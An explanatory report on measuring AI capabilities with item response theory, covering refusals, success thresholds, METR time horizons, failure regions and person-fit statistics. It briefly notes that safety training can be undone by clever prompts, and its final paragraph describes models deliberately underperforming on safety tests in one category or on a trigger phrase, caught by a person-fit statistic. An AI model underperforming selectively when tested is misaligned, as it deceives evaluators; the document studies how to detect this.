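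Harding and Sharadin first define the language model as only its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt, the method of choosing words and the scaffold as background conditions. An ability therefore belongs to the language model alone, whereas most of the estimates in earlier sections belong to a language model together with its scaffold. Harding and Sharadin accept that this division is largely a convention, and that anything that stays the same in every test may as well count as part of the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) later used the same division in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a general scheme for describing evaluations.

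They start with the crudest test, which is to ask the model one question and attribute the ability to it if it answers correctly. They then correct this test in three steps.

The first correction to a one-success standard is to require reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a system called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. It could in principle produce any answer that a real language model produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would begin its output with a particular three-token answer about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. If one success were enough, a lucky run would show that UNIFORM could do arithmetic, law or chemistry. So the test needs many questions, and more reliable success is stronger evidence.

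The second correction separates competence from performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does with it on a given occasion. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a dark room, but he still has the ability. Language models are similarly sensitive to their prompts, and often do better if the prompt includes worked examples or tells them to reason step by step. Failure in one set of conditions therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability. This suggests that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in at least some background conditions.

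Testers who look for the conditions under which a model does best have to confirm the result on new items, because the top score may be inflated by luck. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% whatever the prompt, and testers try 20 prompts on 50 fresh items each. The best prompt will still typically score about 63%.

The third correction excludes coincidence. Kevin might succeed with every vase because he has seen them and memorised the labels, or because he is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, suppose a user tells a language model that the answer to every question should be 57, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Real cases are less obvious. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence followed from another largely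 by using shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences shared words. When they wrote sentences on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which coincidence produces the better score. One imaginary program predicts how far an object will fall by looking up past measurements in a table, and gets 83% of the test items right. Another calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If the test asks about a time not in the table, only the second program can answer. A researcher who thinks understanding consists in performance may prefer the first program, while one who treats performance as evidence of something else may prefer the second.

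With all three corrections, Harding and Sharadin's analysis is roughly that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. They call being directed at X "trying" for convenience, without claiming that the model has a will or intentions.

### Testing whether a model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for trying. A model's output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when testers alter the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when they alter it in a way that doesn't. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 in the sum should change its answer, and writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. A model that answers 57 because it was told to fails the first part of the test. A model that was told to pick a random number between 50 and 60, and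 does so, fails the second part, even if it picks 57. The test doesn't require the output to be correct, so a model can try and fail.

Testers then discard the outputs that were not attempts and calculate the success rate on the rest. This can considerably change what a partial success rate means. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 60 correct answers, 10 wrong answers and 30 refusals. Its ordinary success rate is 60%, but with the refusals excluded it succeeded in 60 of 70 attempts, or 86%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence becomes weaker as testers discard more outputs.

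Their test works best on models that nearly always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model adds correctly 60% of the time, with random errors, and seldom makes the same error twice. If testers reword each question once, the model will answer correctly both times for 36% of the questions. For nearly all the others, its two answers will differ, so the test will not count them as attempts. The remaining answers are almost all correct, so the model appears to succeed nearly every time it tries. A model that always gets the same 40% of sums wrong in the same way would still score 60%. The test therefore overstates the ability of a system like F relative to one like G. Testers could avoid this by comparing how often each answer occurs over many runs, which would fit the proposal's aim.

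Harding and Sharadin point out three other limits. A test of behaviour cannot distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same outputs, such as understanding a language and perfectly imitating someone who does. For some tasks, including translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers can't make the harmless changes the test requires. Several explanations may also fit the same outputs equally well, so researchers may have to look at the computations inside the model.

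An old objection also applies to any conditional analysis of ability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with such a horror of red sweets that he cannot choose to take one. He would succeed if he chose to, but it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Similarly, if training had made a language model completely incapable of trying to write hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would probably say that the training had removed the ability.

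Harding and Sharadin think that actual safety training is different because it leaves the ability in place. Models attempt harmful tasks less often, but a clever prompt or a little further training can usually bring the behaviour back. For the extreme case, they suggest adding that some action leading to the result must be practically available to the model, meaning that it has a reasonable chance of taking that action. Jaster's account avoids the problem more directly. If there are no relevant situations in which someone intends to do a thing, there is no share of successes among them, and so no ability.

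### What item response models can supply

Item response models were not designed to meet these conditions, but they partly meet the first because they predict how reliably a system will succeed at each level of difficulty. But they can't distinguish F from G if the response matrix has only one run per item. A predicted chance of 60% may mean that the system solves each item of that difficulty 60% of the time, or that it always solves the same 60% of them. To find out which, testers need repeated runs and an extra term such as Nguyen and Fithian's ρ.

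Item response models only partly separate competence from performance. A slip parameter allows for occasional lapses, but the estimate still describes the system under the test conditions. If the prompt suits the system poorly on every item, testers can't use the model to distinguish this from low ability. They can vary the prompt or the scaffold and estimate its effect, as Bulut did for scaffolds, but only for the conditions they have tried.

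Coincidental success is even harder to account for. A guessing floor allows for random luck, on average, but not for memorised answers or shortcuts that work on most of the items. Chen and colleagues' look-up table would get a higher ability estimate than the program that uses Newton's laws. If a system has memorised a few hard items, a person-fit statistic may detect the unusual pattern in its results. But a system that has memorised the whole benchmark looks like a very able one, and only new items or an examination of how it reached its answers would reveal the difference.

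An ordinary response matrix doesn't show whether the system was trying, because a refusal and a failed attempt are usually both recorded as 0. In the example with 30 refusals, if all the items are equally difficult, the Rasch model puts the system's ability 0.41 above their difficulty when testers count the refusals as failures and 1.79 above it when testers leave them out. The second figure may be closer to what the system can do when it tries. But if the system refused only questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out makes it look much more able than it is.

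## Where to set the threshold

Even when testers have dealt with the refusals and know a system's success rate at every level of difficulty, they still have to choose how high the rate must be before they say the system can do a task. Most of the ability estimates in earlier sections use 50%, which is a convention for locating the curve and has little to do with competence.

### The difficulty at which success reaches p

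The curve is steepest at 50%, so a given error in the measured success rate causes the smallest error in the estimated ability there. Ord explains METR's choice of 50% similarly, as the easiest level to estimate robustly. But how useful a 50% success rate is depends on the task. It would be excellent for a geologist drilling for oil but useless for a pocket calculator.

For any other success rate p, we can set P equal to p in the two-parameter model and solve for the difficulty:

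p = σ(a(θ − b))

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

b<sub>p</sub> = θ − ln(p/(1 − p))/a

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. For items with a discrimination of 1.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Odds | Hardest items that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | θ |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | θ − 0.92 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | θ − 1.96 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | θ − 3.06 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | θ − 4.60 |

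Above 99%, each nine added to the threshold (99.9%, 99.99%) moves the corresponding point about 1.5 units of difficulty further below θ. All these distances are half as long with a discrimination of 3 and three times as long with 0.5, where the 99% point is 9.2 units below θ. The choice of threshold therefore matters most when success falls slowly as items get harder.

Slips make strict thresholds even harder to meet. If a system still fails 2% of the easiest items, the ceiling d is 0.98 and the odds in the formula become p/(d − p). The 95% point moves from 1.96 to 2.30 below θ, and there is no 99% point, because the success rate cannot exceed 98% on any item.

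### 50% and 80% time horizons

METR publishes an 80% time horizon beside each 50% one. In the notation used earlier for its curve, with natural logarithms, the horizon at success rate p is

h<sub>p</sub> = h × ((1 − p)/p)<sup>1/β</sup>

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a March note by METR (2026) on modelling choices. Those for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in the online comment series *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord.

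| Language model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week. If its ratio is in this range, its 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours.

The newer models look less reliable relative to their 50% horizons, but part of this comes from the shape of METR's curve. The equation predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallow. As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. METR also tried giving all language models the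 same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other curve it tried. With that shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are about 8.4 and 1.6 hours, a ratio of 5.

At higher success rates, the estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours and compares METR's equation, using the slope implied by Opus 4.6's two horizons, with Ord's model, which assumes a constant risk of failure.

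| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's equation | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Constant risk | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 53 minutes | 10 minutes |

The two 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 30. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It estimates that each range of lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. That is consistent with a simple calculation, since a system with a 99% success rate would pass all 300 tasks only about 5% of the time if they were independent. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had wrong answer keys, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

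The rate of progress depends much less on the threshold. Ord reports that Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. A stricter standard therefore mainly delays when systems meet it. Under Ord's constant-risk equation, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every four months, as they have recently, the delay is about two years.

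Some published thresholds contain a second threshold. In BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues also calculate horizons at 80% success, and find that these are mostly under an hour even for the best systems in their data. But before fitting their model, they counted a system as solving one of METR's tasks if it succeeded in at least half of its runs, so four successes in eight runs counted the same as eight. For METR's tasks, their 80% is therefore the chance that a system succeeds at least half the time, which is a weaker standard than succeeding on 80% of attempts.

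A threshold met on a benchmark may also not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. They were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain some of the gap, but the conversion error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

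### How examiners set a pass mark

Examining bodies have long had to divide a scale of scores into pass and fail. They call the dividing point a cut score and usually ask a panel of experts to set it.

In the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, each panellist imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of success on each item. The sum of these estimates is the cut score. For the five-item test described earlier, estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would give a cut score of 3 out of 5. Under the Rasch model, the ability with an expected score of 3 was 0.59, so that is the cut on the ability scale.

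The bookmark method, from the 1990s, starts with an item response model. Panellists receive a booklet of items in order of difficulty and place a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below two thirds. If the item at the bookmark has difficulty b and discrimination a, the cut is

θ<sub>cut</sub> = b + ln(2)/a

because a chance of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1. With a discrimination of 1.5, the cut is 0.46 above the item's difficulty. It would be 0.92 above if the convention were 80%, and equal to the difficulty if it were 50%. In theory this makes no difference, because panellists working to a stricter convention should place their bookmarks at easier items. In practice they tend to adjust too little, so the convention affects who passes.

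A threshold of two thirds has some mathematical basis, because an item's information multiplied by the chance of success, P, is a²P²(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 2/3. But this concerns how much we learn about ability from a right answer, and has no bearing on how much ability a job requires.

AI evaluators seem to have made little use of either method. They more often compare a system with a group of people or pick a round number. One obstacle is the difficulty of predicting what a borderline system would get wrong. An experienced teacher has met hundreds of students who barely passed and knows roughly what they get wrong, but nobody has that kind of experience with a system that adds ten-digit numbers and fails on two-digit ones. A panel could more easily judge how many errors in the work a hospital or a software company could tolerate.

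### Thresholds from costs

Suppose someone is deciding whether to let a system do a task. A success brings a gain G and a failure a loss L, both compared with not using the system. Using it is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

p > L/(L + G)

At this threshold the odds of success are L/G. Putting them into the earlier formula gives the hardest items worth delegating:

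b = θ − ln(L/G)/a

The 50% point is therefore the right standard when a failure costs exactly as much as a success gains.

Suppose a system decides whether to renew routine prescriptions, and that each correct decision saves £5 of a doctor's time while each wrong one costs £500 on average (the figures are invented). The success rate then has to exceed 99%, and with a discrimination of 1.5 the system should handle only cases whose difficulty is at least 3.1 units below its ability, θ. If a pharmacist catches nine errors in ten at little expense, the average loss falls to about £50. The same system then needs a success rate of only 91%, and the difficulty limit rises to 1.5 units below θ.

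The threshold for a dangerous ability should reflect the attacker's costs. If a failed attempt at fraud costs £10 in computing and a success brings in £100,000, trying is profitable at any success rate above 0.01%. By the same formula, it is profitable on tasks up to 6.1 units *above* the system's ability. Most people would say, correctly for most purposes, that the system can't do such tasks.

Repetition widens the contrast. A system that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of handling 100 patients without an error. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, so the second does not apply to a system that fails the same task in every run. Failed attacks may also alert the victim, which makes trying riskier.

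These calculations take the success rate as known. When it is uncertain, testers also have to decide how sure they must be that a system meets the standard. Let q be the probability that it does, A the cost of wrongly affirming the ability and D the cost of wrongly denying it. Affirming has the lower expected cost when (1 − q)A is less than qD, or

q > A/(A + D)

If wrongly trusting a medical system is 99 times worse than wrongly rejecting it, testers should be at least 99% sure before they say that it has the ability. If overlooking a dangerous ability is 99 times worse than a false alarm, they should treat the system as having it once the probability passes 1%. The two cases therefore differ in how much evidence testers need before saying that a system "can" do something, as well as in the success rate it must reach.

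### Thresholds in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators have begun to state such thresholds openly. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the decision that a test will inform. In its example, someone is deciding whether to release an AI system and worries that software developers at power plants or similar sites could use it for sabotage. The paper sets the threshold at writing code that spreads through the site's network and causes damage 10% of the time.

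The 10% figure is only an illustration, and whether success on 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat, according to Gekker and colleagues. A dangerous system can pass if the threshold is too lax, but making it too strict holds back useful systems and may lead people to stop believing the warnings. Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts agree on thresholds when they design the test, to avoid arguing about them once the results are in.

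The 10% is ambiguous in the same way as the 50% of systems F and G, since attempts may work one time in ten on any network or every time on one network in ten. In the second case, defenders could look for the vulnerable networks and repair them. The threshold also determines how much testing is needed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it takes 29 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%.

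McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) prefer two thresholds to one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. They say a developer should state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous ability and which would "rule out" one, justify both ranges, and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. In their worked example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, because science undergraduates score 60% and the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only weak evidence that the system has the skill, so the developer would need to run further tests.

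Failing an easy test is good evidence that a system would also fail the harder real task, but passing it is weak evidence that the system would succeed at that task. To show that a system has an ability, testers need a test at least as hard as the real task. Concluding from a failed test that a system lacks the ability assumes that it was trying and that the prompts and tools suited it. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to report these conditions too. Their standard covers only the quality of reporting, though, so a developer could choose a poor threshold, describe it fully and still comply.

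### How a fixed cut makes progress look sudden

A threshold turns gradual progress into an abrupt change of verdict. Suppose a system's ability rises by one unit a year and in year 3 reaches the difficulty of an item with a discrimination of 1.5. The last row shows a task that requires correct answers to ten such items in succession.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
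| Success on one item | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| "Can do it" at 80% | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Success on all ten | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 13% | 62% | 90% |

Ability rises at a constant rate throughout, but the second row alone would suggest that it appears between years 3 and 4. The third row alone shows almost nothing for three years and then a rapid rise.

Some researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo pointed out that most of these reports relied on all-or-nothing scoring, such as requiring every digit of a sum to be correct. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly with size. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing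 systems by choosing a harsher score.

Critics replied that people who ask for a sum want the whole answer, so a sharp rise in fully correct answers matters to them even if the digits improved gradually. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised another objection after plotting performance against how well each model predicted text, instead of against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain quality and then began to rise, even when scoring gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but it does not explain every jump.

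Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can look like a sudden leap on a chart of time horizons.

Safety testers risk using a test that shows nothing until it is too late. Gekker and colleagues note that under pass-or-fail grading, a system that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the last step scores zero. They recommend scoring intermediate steps and including tasks below the threshold, so that testers can see when a system is approaching it.

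### Errors near the cut

A threshold also magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose the threshold is an ability of 1 and the test has a standard error of 0.30, about what 20 well-chosen items give. A system with a true ability of 0.4 will pass by chance only 2% of the time, but one with a true ability of 0.8 will pass 25% of the time. If a developer tests five versions of a system, each with a true ability of 0.8, at least one will pass about 77% of the time. Misclassification is therefore most common when many systems have abilities close to the threshold, as leading systems often do.

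Testers can allow for this by moving the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error would be. If they knew nothing about the system beforehand, they need an estimate of at least 1.70 to be 99% sure that its ability is above 1, and an estimate of at most 0.30 to be 99% sure that it is below 1. A medical regulator would insist on the first standard and a safety evaluator on the second. An estimate between 0.30 and 1.70 is inconclusive, much like a score between STREAM's two ranges.

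Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of a system near a threshold. If the threshold were a 50% horizon of one eight-hour working day, METR's estimate of 12 hours would put the model well above it. But when METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research tasks on which the model had done very well. A rough correction for errors in the human times, using all the tasks, gave 7 hours 38 minutes. The confidence interval Cotra gives includes both a working day and a working week.

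More long tasks would help narrow the intervals. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR calculates these intervals as if the human times were exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

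### Publishing the whole curve

Publishing each system's curve without a threshold would avoid the choice. Readers can use θ and a to work out the difficulty at any success rate they care about. An 80% threshold separates a system that succeeds 79% of the time from one that succeeds 81% of the time, but groups the second with one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. A doctor and a fraud investigator also face different consequences from errors, so no single threshold suits both.

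This is a good argument against building a threshold into the measurement, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system or let it renew prescriptions. If they choose the threshold after seeing the curve, they can easily pick one that supports the decision they already wanted. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to say when they set their ranges. It is sensible for testers to publish the curve with its margins of error, and for whoever makes each decision to set a threshold in advance and state the consequences they weighed in choosing it.

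The ends of the curve matter most for medicine and for rare but dangerous successes, but they are mostly extrapolation, as the two 99% horizons of 19 seconds and 10 minutes show. The middle gives only an average over tasks of the same difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify the first third in advance could rely on GPT-5 for those two-hour tasks, even though its 80% horizon is 25 minutes.

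## Failures that an average conceals

METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on each two-hour task and learned which ones it always completed and which it always failed. Someone deciding what work to give the system needs to know beforehand which tasks it will fail, and can know this only if the failed tasks have something recognisable in common.

Suppose long runs of carries occur in 5% of the sums in a benchmark. System H gets all of those sums wrong and the rest right. System J has a 5% chance of error on each sum. Both average 95% accuracy, but they are very different to use.

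| | System H | System J |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 95% | 95% |
| Average after a majority vote over three runs | 95% | 99.3% |
| Success for a user with long carries in half of all sums | 50% | 95% |
| Success for a user with long carries in every sum | 0% | 95% |

The sums with long carries are a failure region for H, a describable set of items that H fails far more often than its ability estimate predicts. The estimate doesn't reveal this region because the Rasch model bases it only on the total score. If all the items have a difficulty of 0, the model gives both systems an ability of 2.94 and predicts a 95% chance of success on every item, including those that H never solves.

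A two-parameter model might separate the two systems. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tested language models on medical questions and found that models with the same accuracy had abilities up to two units apart. But each system still gets a single ability score, and nobody could trace H's score back to the carries.

### Two older studies

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a failure region by guessing where it would be. They suspected that systems judging whether one sentence follows from another answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut works if the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training data of a popular benchmark, 2,158 pairs with this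 overlap supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so a system could rely on it and lose very little accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs. On half of them, the shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it gave the wrong answer. BERT scored 84% on the benchmark's ordinary test. On the new pairs, it scored at least 95% where the shortcuts gave the right answer, but only 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups where they didn't. Guessing would have scored 50%, so BERT was evidently following a wrong rule.

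When the researchers added examples of every kind to the training data, BERT got nearly all the new pairs right. When they held some kinds back, BERT could handle sentences with the subject and object swapped even though it had not been trained on any, but it still failed every misleading passive sentence.

Later models do better on difficult sentence structures, especially if they can reason before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested them on sentences with nested clauses. Claude's accuracy on hard questions about heavily nested sentences was 18% when it answered directly and 59% when it reasoned first.

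Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a range of easy items on which a model never fails. They tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text, and ranked the items by how hard people expected them to be. The models succeeded less often on harder items, but with few exceptions they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items.

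These errors don't establish that the models had failure regions, because they could be random slips, which a characteristic curve with a ceiling below 1 would describe. Zhou and colleagues also left out systems that reason at length or use tools, as most leading systems now do.

### Examples from recent systems

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports very small problems that GPT-5.2 got wrong when it answered directly without tools. It was off by 100 when it multiplied 127 by 82. It also judged a string of 11 brackets balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of brackets.

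Other researchers have found entire kinds of task that leading systems can't do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate connected parts of a picture, with five items each. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items and none in 11 of the 17 kinds, while three people averaged 96%. If these 85 items were part of a 1,700-item benchmark and GPT-5.5 solved all the others, it would score 95.5%.

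*AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, on a scale from A (least urgent) to D (most urgent). It includes 170 borderline cases in which either of two neighbouring answers is acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B gave an acceptable answer in 83% of them, including all 91 cases on the border between C and D, but only 4 of the 31 between A and B. The model tended to answer C regardless of the case, so it overstated the urgency of mild ones.

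A failure region can also depend on how a question is written. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added irrelevant details to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time. The details did the most damage on problems that the models had rated as easy, which users are also least likely to check.

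### Breakdowns and residuals

The simplest way to look for a failure region is to divide the items into groups, for instance by subject or demand level, and compare success rates. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

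A low success rate on one group of questions can have several causes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 answered 53% and 58% of electronics questions correctly, compared with 80–87% in several subjects where most questions contained only text. Every electronics question had a figure. The models may have been bad at reading figures or bad at electronics, or the questions may have been harder.

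Residuals help with the last possibility. A residual is the difference between a result and the fitted curve's prediction, Y − P. For a group of items, testers can add up the residuals and divide by the spread they would expect from chance:

z = Σ(Y<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>) / √ΣP<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>)

Suppose the curve gives a system a 90% chance of solving each of 20 electronics items, and the system solves 12. That is 6 fewer than the expected 18. The standard deviation is 1.34, so z is −4.5, which is far too low to be chance. If the curve had given the system a 60% chance on each item, the expected number would have been 12.

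Because the predictions come from the results of many systems, residuals can fail to reveal failures that the systems share. In *AutoformBench* (2026), systems formalise advanced mathematics in a language that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5 solved all 25 tasks from a book on high-dimensional statistics but only one of eight from a book on algebraic geometry. Seven of the other eight systems also solved at most one of those eight tasks. A fitted model would estimate that the tasks are difficult, so Opus 5's failures on them would not look unusual. That interpretation is probably right, since the results by book showed no broad pattern of specialisation.

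Models can also fail the same questions for reasons other than difficulty. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models had nearly perfect accuracy but made identical errors on the hardest questions, with the errors concentrated in calculating probabilities and in knowledge that is still changing. When every system has the same weakness, the items it affects look just like hard items in the response matrix. To distinguish a shared weakness from difficulty, testers need an outside standard, such as demand ratings or the people who scored 96% on the visual tasks.

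Human standards of difficulty may fit a system less well when it reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning budget grew, the difficulty of items for the model diverged from their difficulty for people. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam, found that extra reasoning changed both how many items models solved and which ones. A breakdown of results at one reasoning setting may therefore be wrong at another.

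### Differential item functioning

Examining bodies also check for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores might be harder for children who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the idea to study translated benchmarks. They tested just over 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MGSM, which has school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in seven languages. They then fitted a separate Rasch model for each language.

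Each of these scales has its own zero, so a difficulty in Swahili can't be compared directly with one in English. To line up the scales, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. For any other item, the shift is

Δb = b<sub>Swahili</sub> − b<sub>English</sub> − average difference for the anchors

Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili, and one item is 2.3 units harder. The item's shift is the remaining 1.5 units, which the models' general weakness in Swahili doesn't explain. A shift of this size would lower an 80% chance of success on the item to 47%.

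The test flags an item if its shift is too large to be chance. Dhar and colleagues concluded that the instability came from particular items, not from a language as a whole. The choice of anchors may exaggerate the instability, because using the most stable items as the reference makes the others look less stable. Even without anchors, though, some MGSM items kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved through almost the whole ranking. MGSM item difficulties in French and Telugu had a rank correlation of only 0.19.

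A sound item can still be flagged. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 items written for American school tests and found that many of the words associated with differential item functioning belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. With AI systems too, someone has to read the items to tell whether a shift comes from a poor translation, which is a fault in the test, or from a real weakness that users of that language should know about.

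### Person-fit statistics

Differential item functioning compares groups, so it can't detect a failure peculiar to one system. Person-fit statistics can, because they measure how unusual a single system's row of results is. One of the most popular is l<sub>z</sub>, introduced in 1985. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives it as

l<sub>z</sub> = Σ(Y<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>)w<sub>j</sub> / √Σw<sub>j</sub>²P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>)

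The weight w<sub>j</sub> is ln(P<sub>j</sub>/(1 − P<sub>j</sub>)), which under the Rasch model is θ − b<sub>j</sub>. It is positive for items the system should pass and negative for items it should fail, so an unexpected pass or failure lowers l<sub>z</sub>.

Systems C and D from the earlier five-item test each solved three items and had a Rasch ability of 0.59. C solved the three easiest and D the three hardest.

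| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance, P | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Weight, w | 2.59 | 1.59 | 0.59 | −0.41 | −1.41 | |
| C's results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (Y − P)w for C | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| D's results | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (Y − P)w for D | −2.41 | −1.32 | 0.21 | −0.25 | −1.13 | −4.90 |

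The denominator is 1.11 for both systems, so l<sub>z</sub> is 0.99 for C and −4.4 for D. Almost half of D's total comes from its failure on the easiest item. On a long test, testers usually treat l<sub>z</sub> as following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a value below −1.64 should occur about 5% of the time. Five items are too few for that approximation, but we can check the result by comparing the ten ways to solve three items out of five. D's pattern is the least likely, and only about one in 720 systems that solve three of these items should produce it.

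Sinharay explains that l<sub>z</sub> varies less than the bell curve implies when testers use the same answers to estimate ability and to compute l<sub>z</sub>, so the usual cut-offs miss some unusual rows. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001 that fixes this for long tests. Here it changes D's l<sub>z</sub> only from −4.4 to −4.5.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried l<sub>z</sub> on language models that they had told to be as cautious as possible during a safety test. Some models followed this instruction only in their weakest category of harm, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a cut-off that flagged 10% of ordinary models, l<sub>z</sub> flagged 90% of the runs with caution in the weakest category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. When the models were cautious on every item, it flagged only 35%, because consistent caution mostly looks like higher ability.

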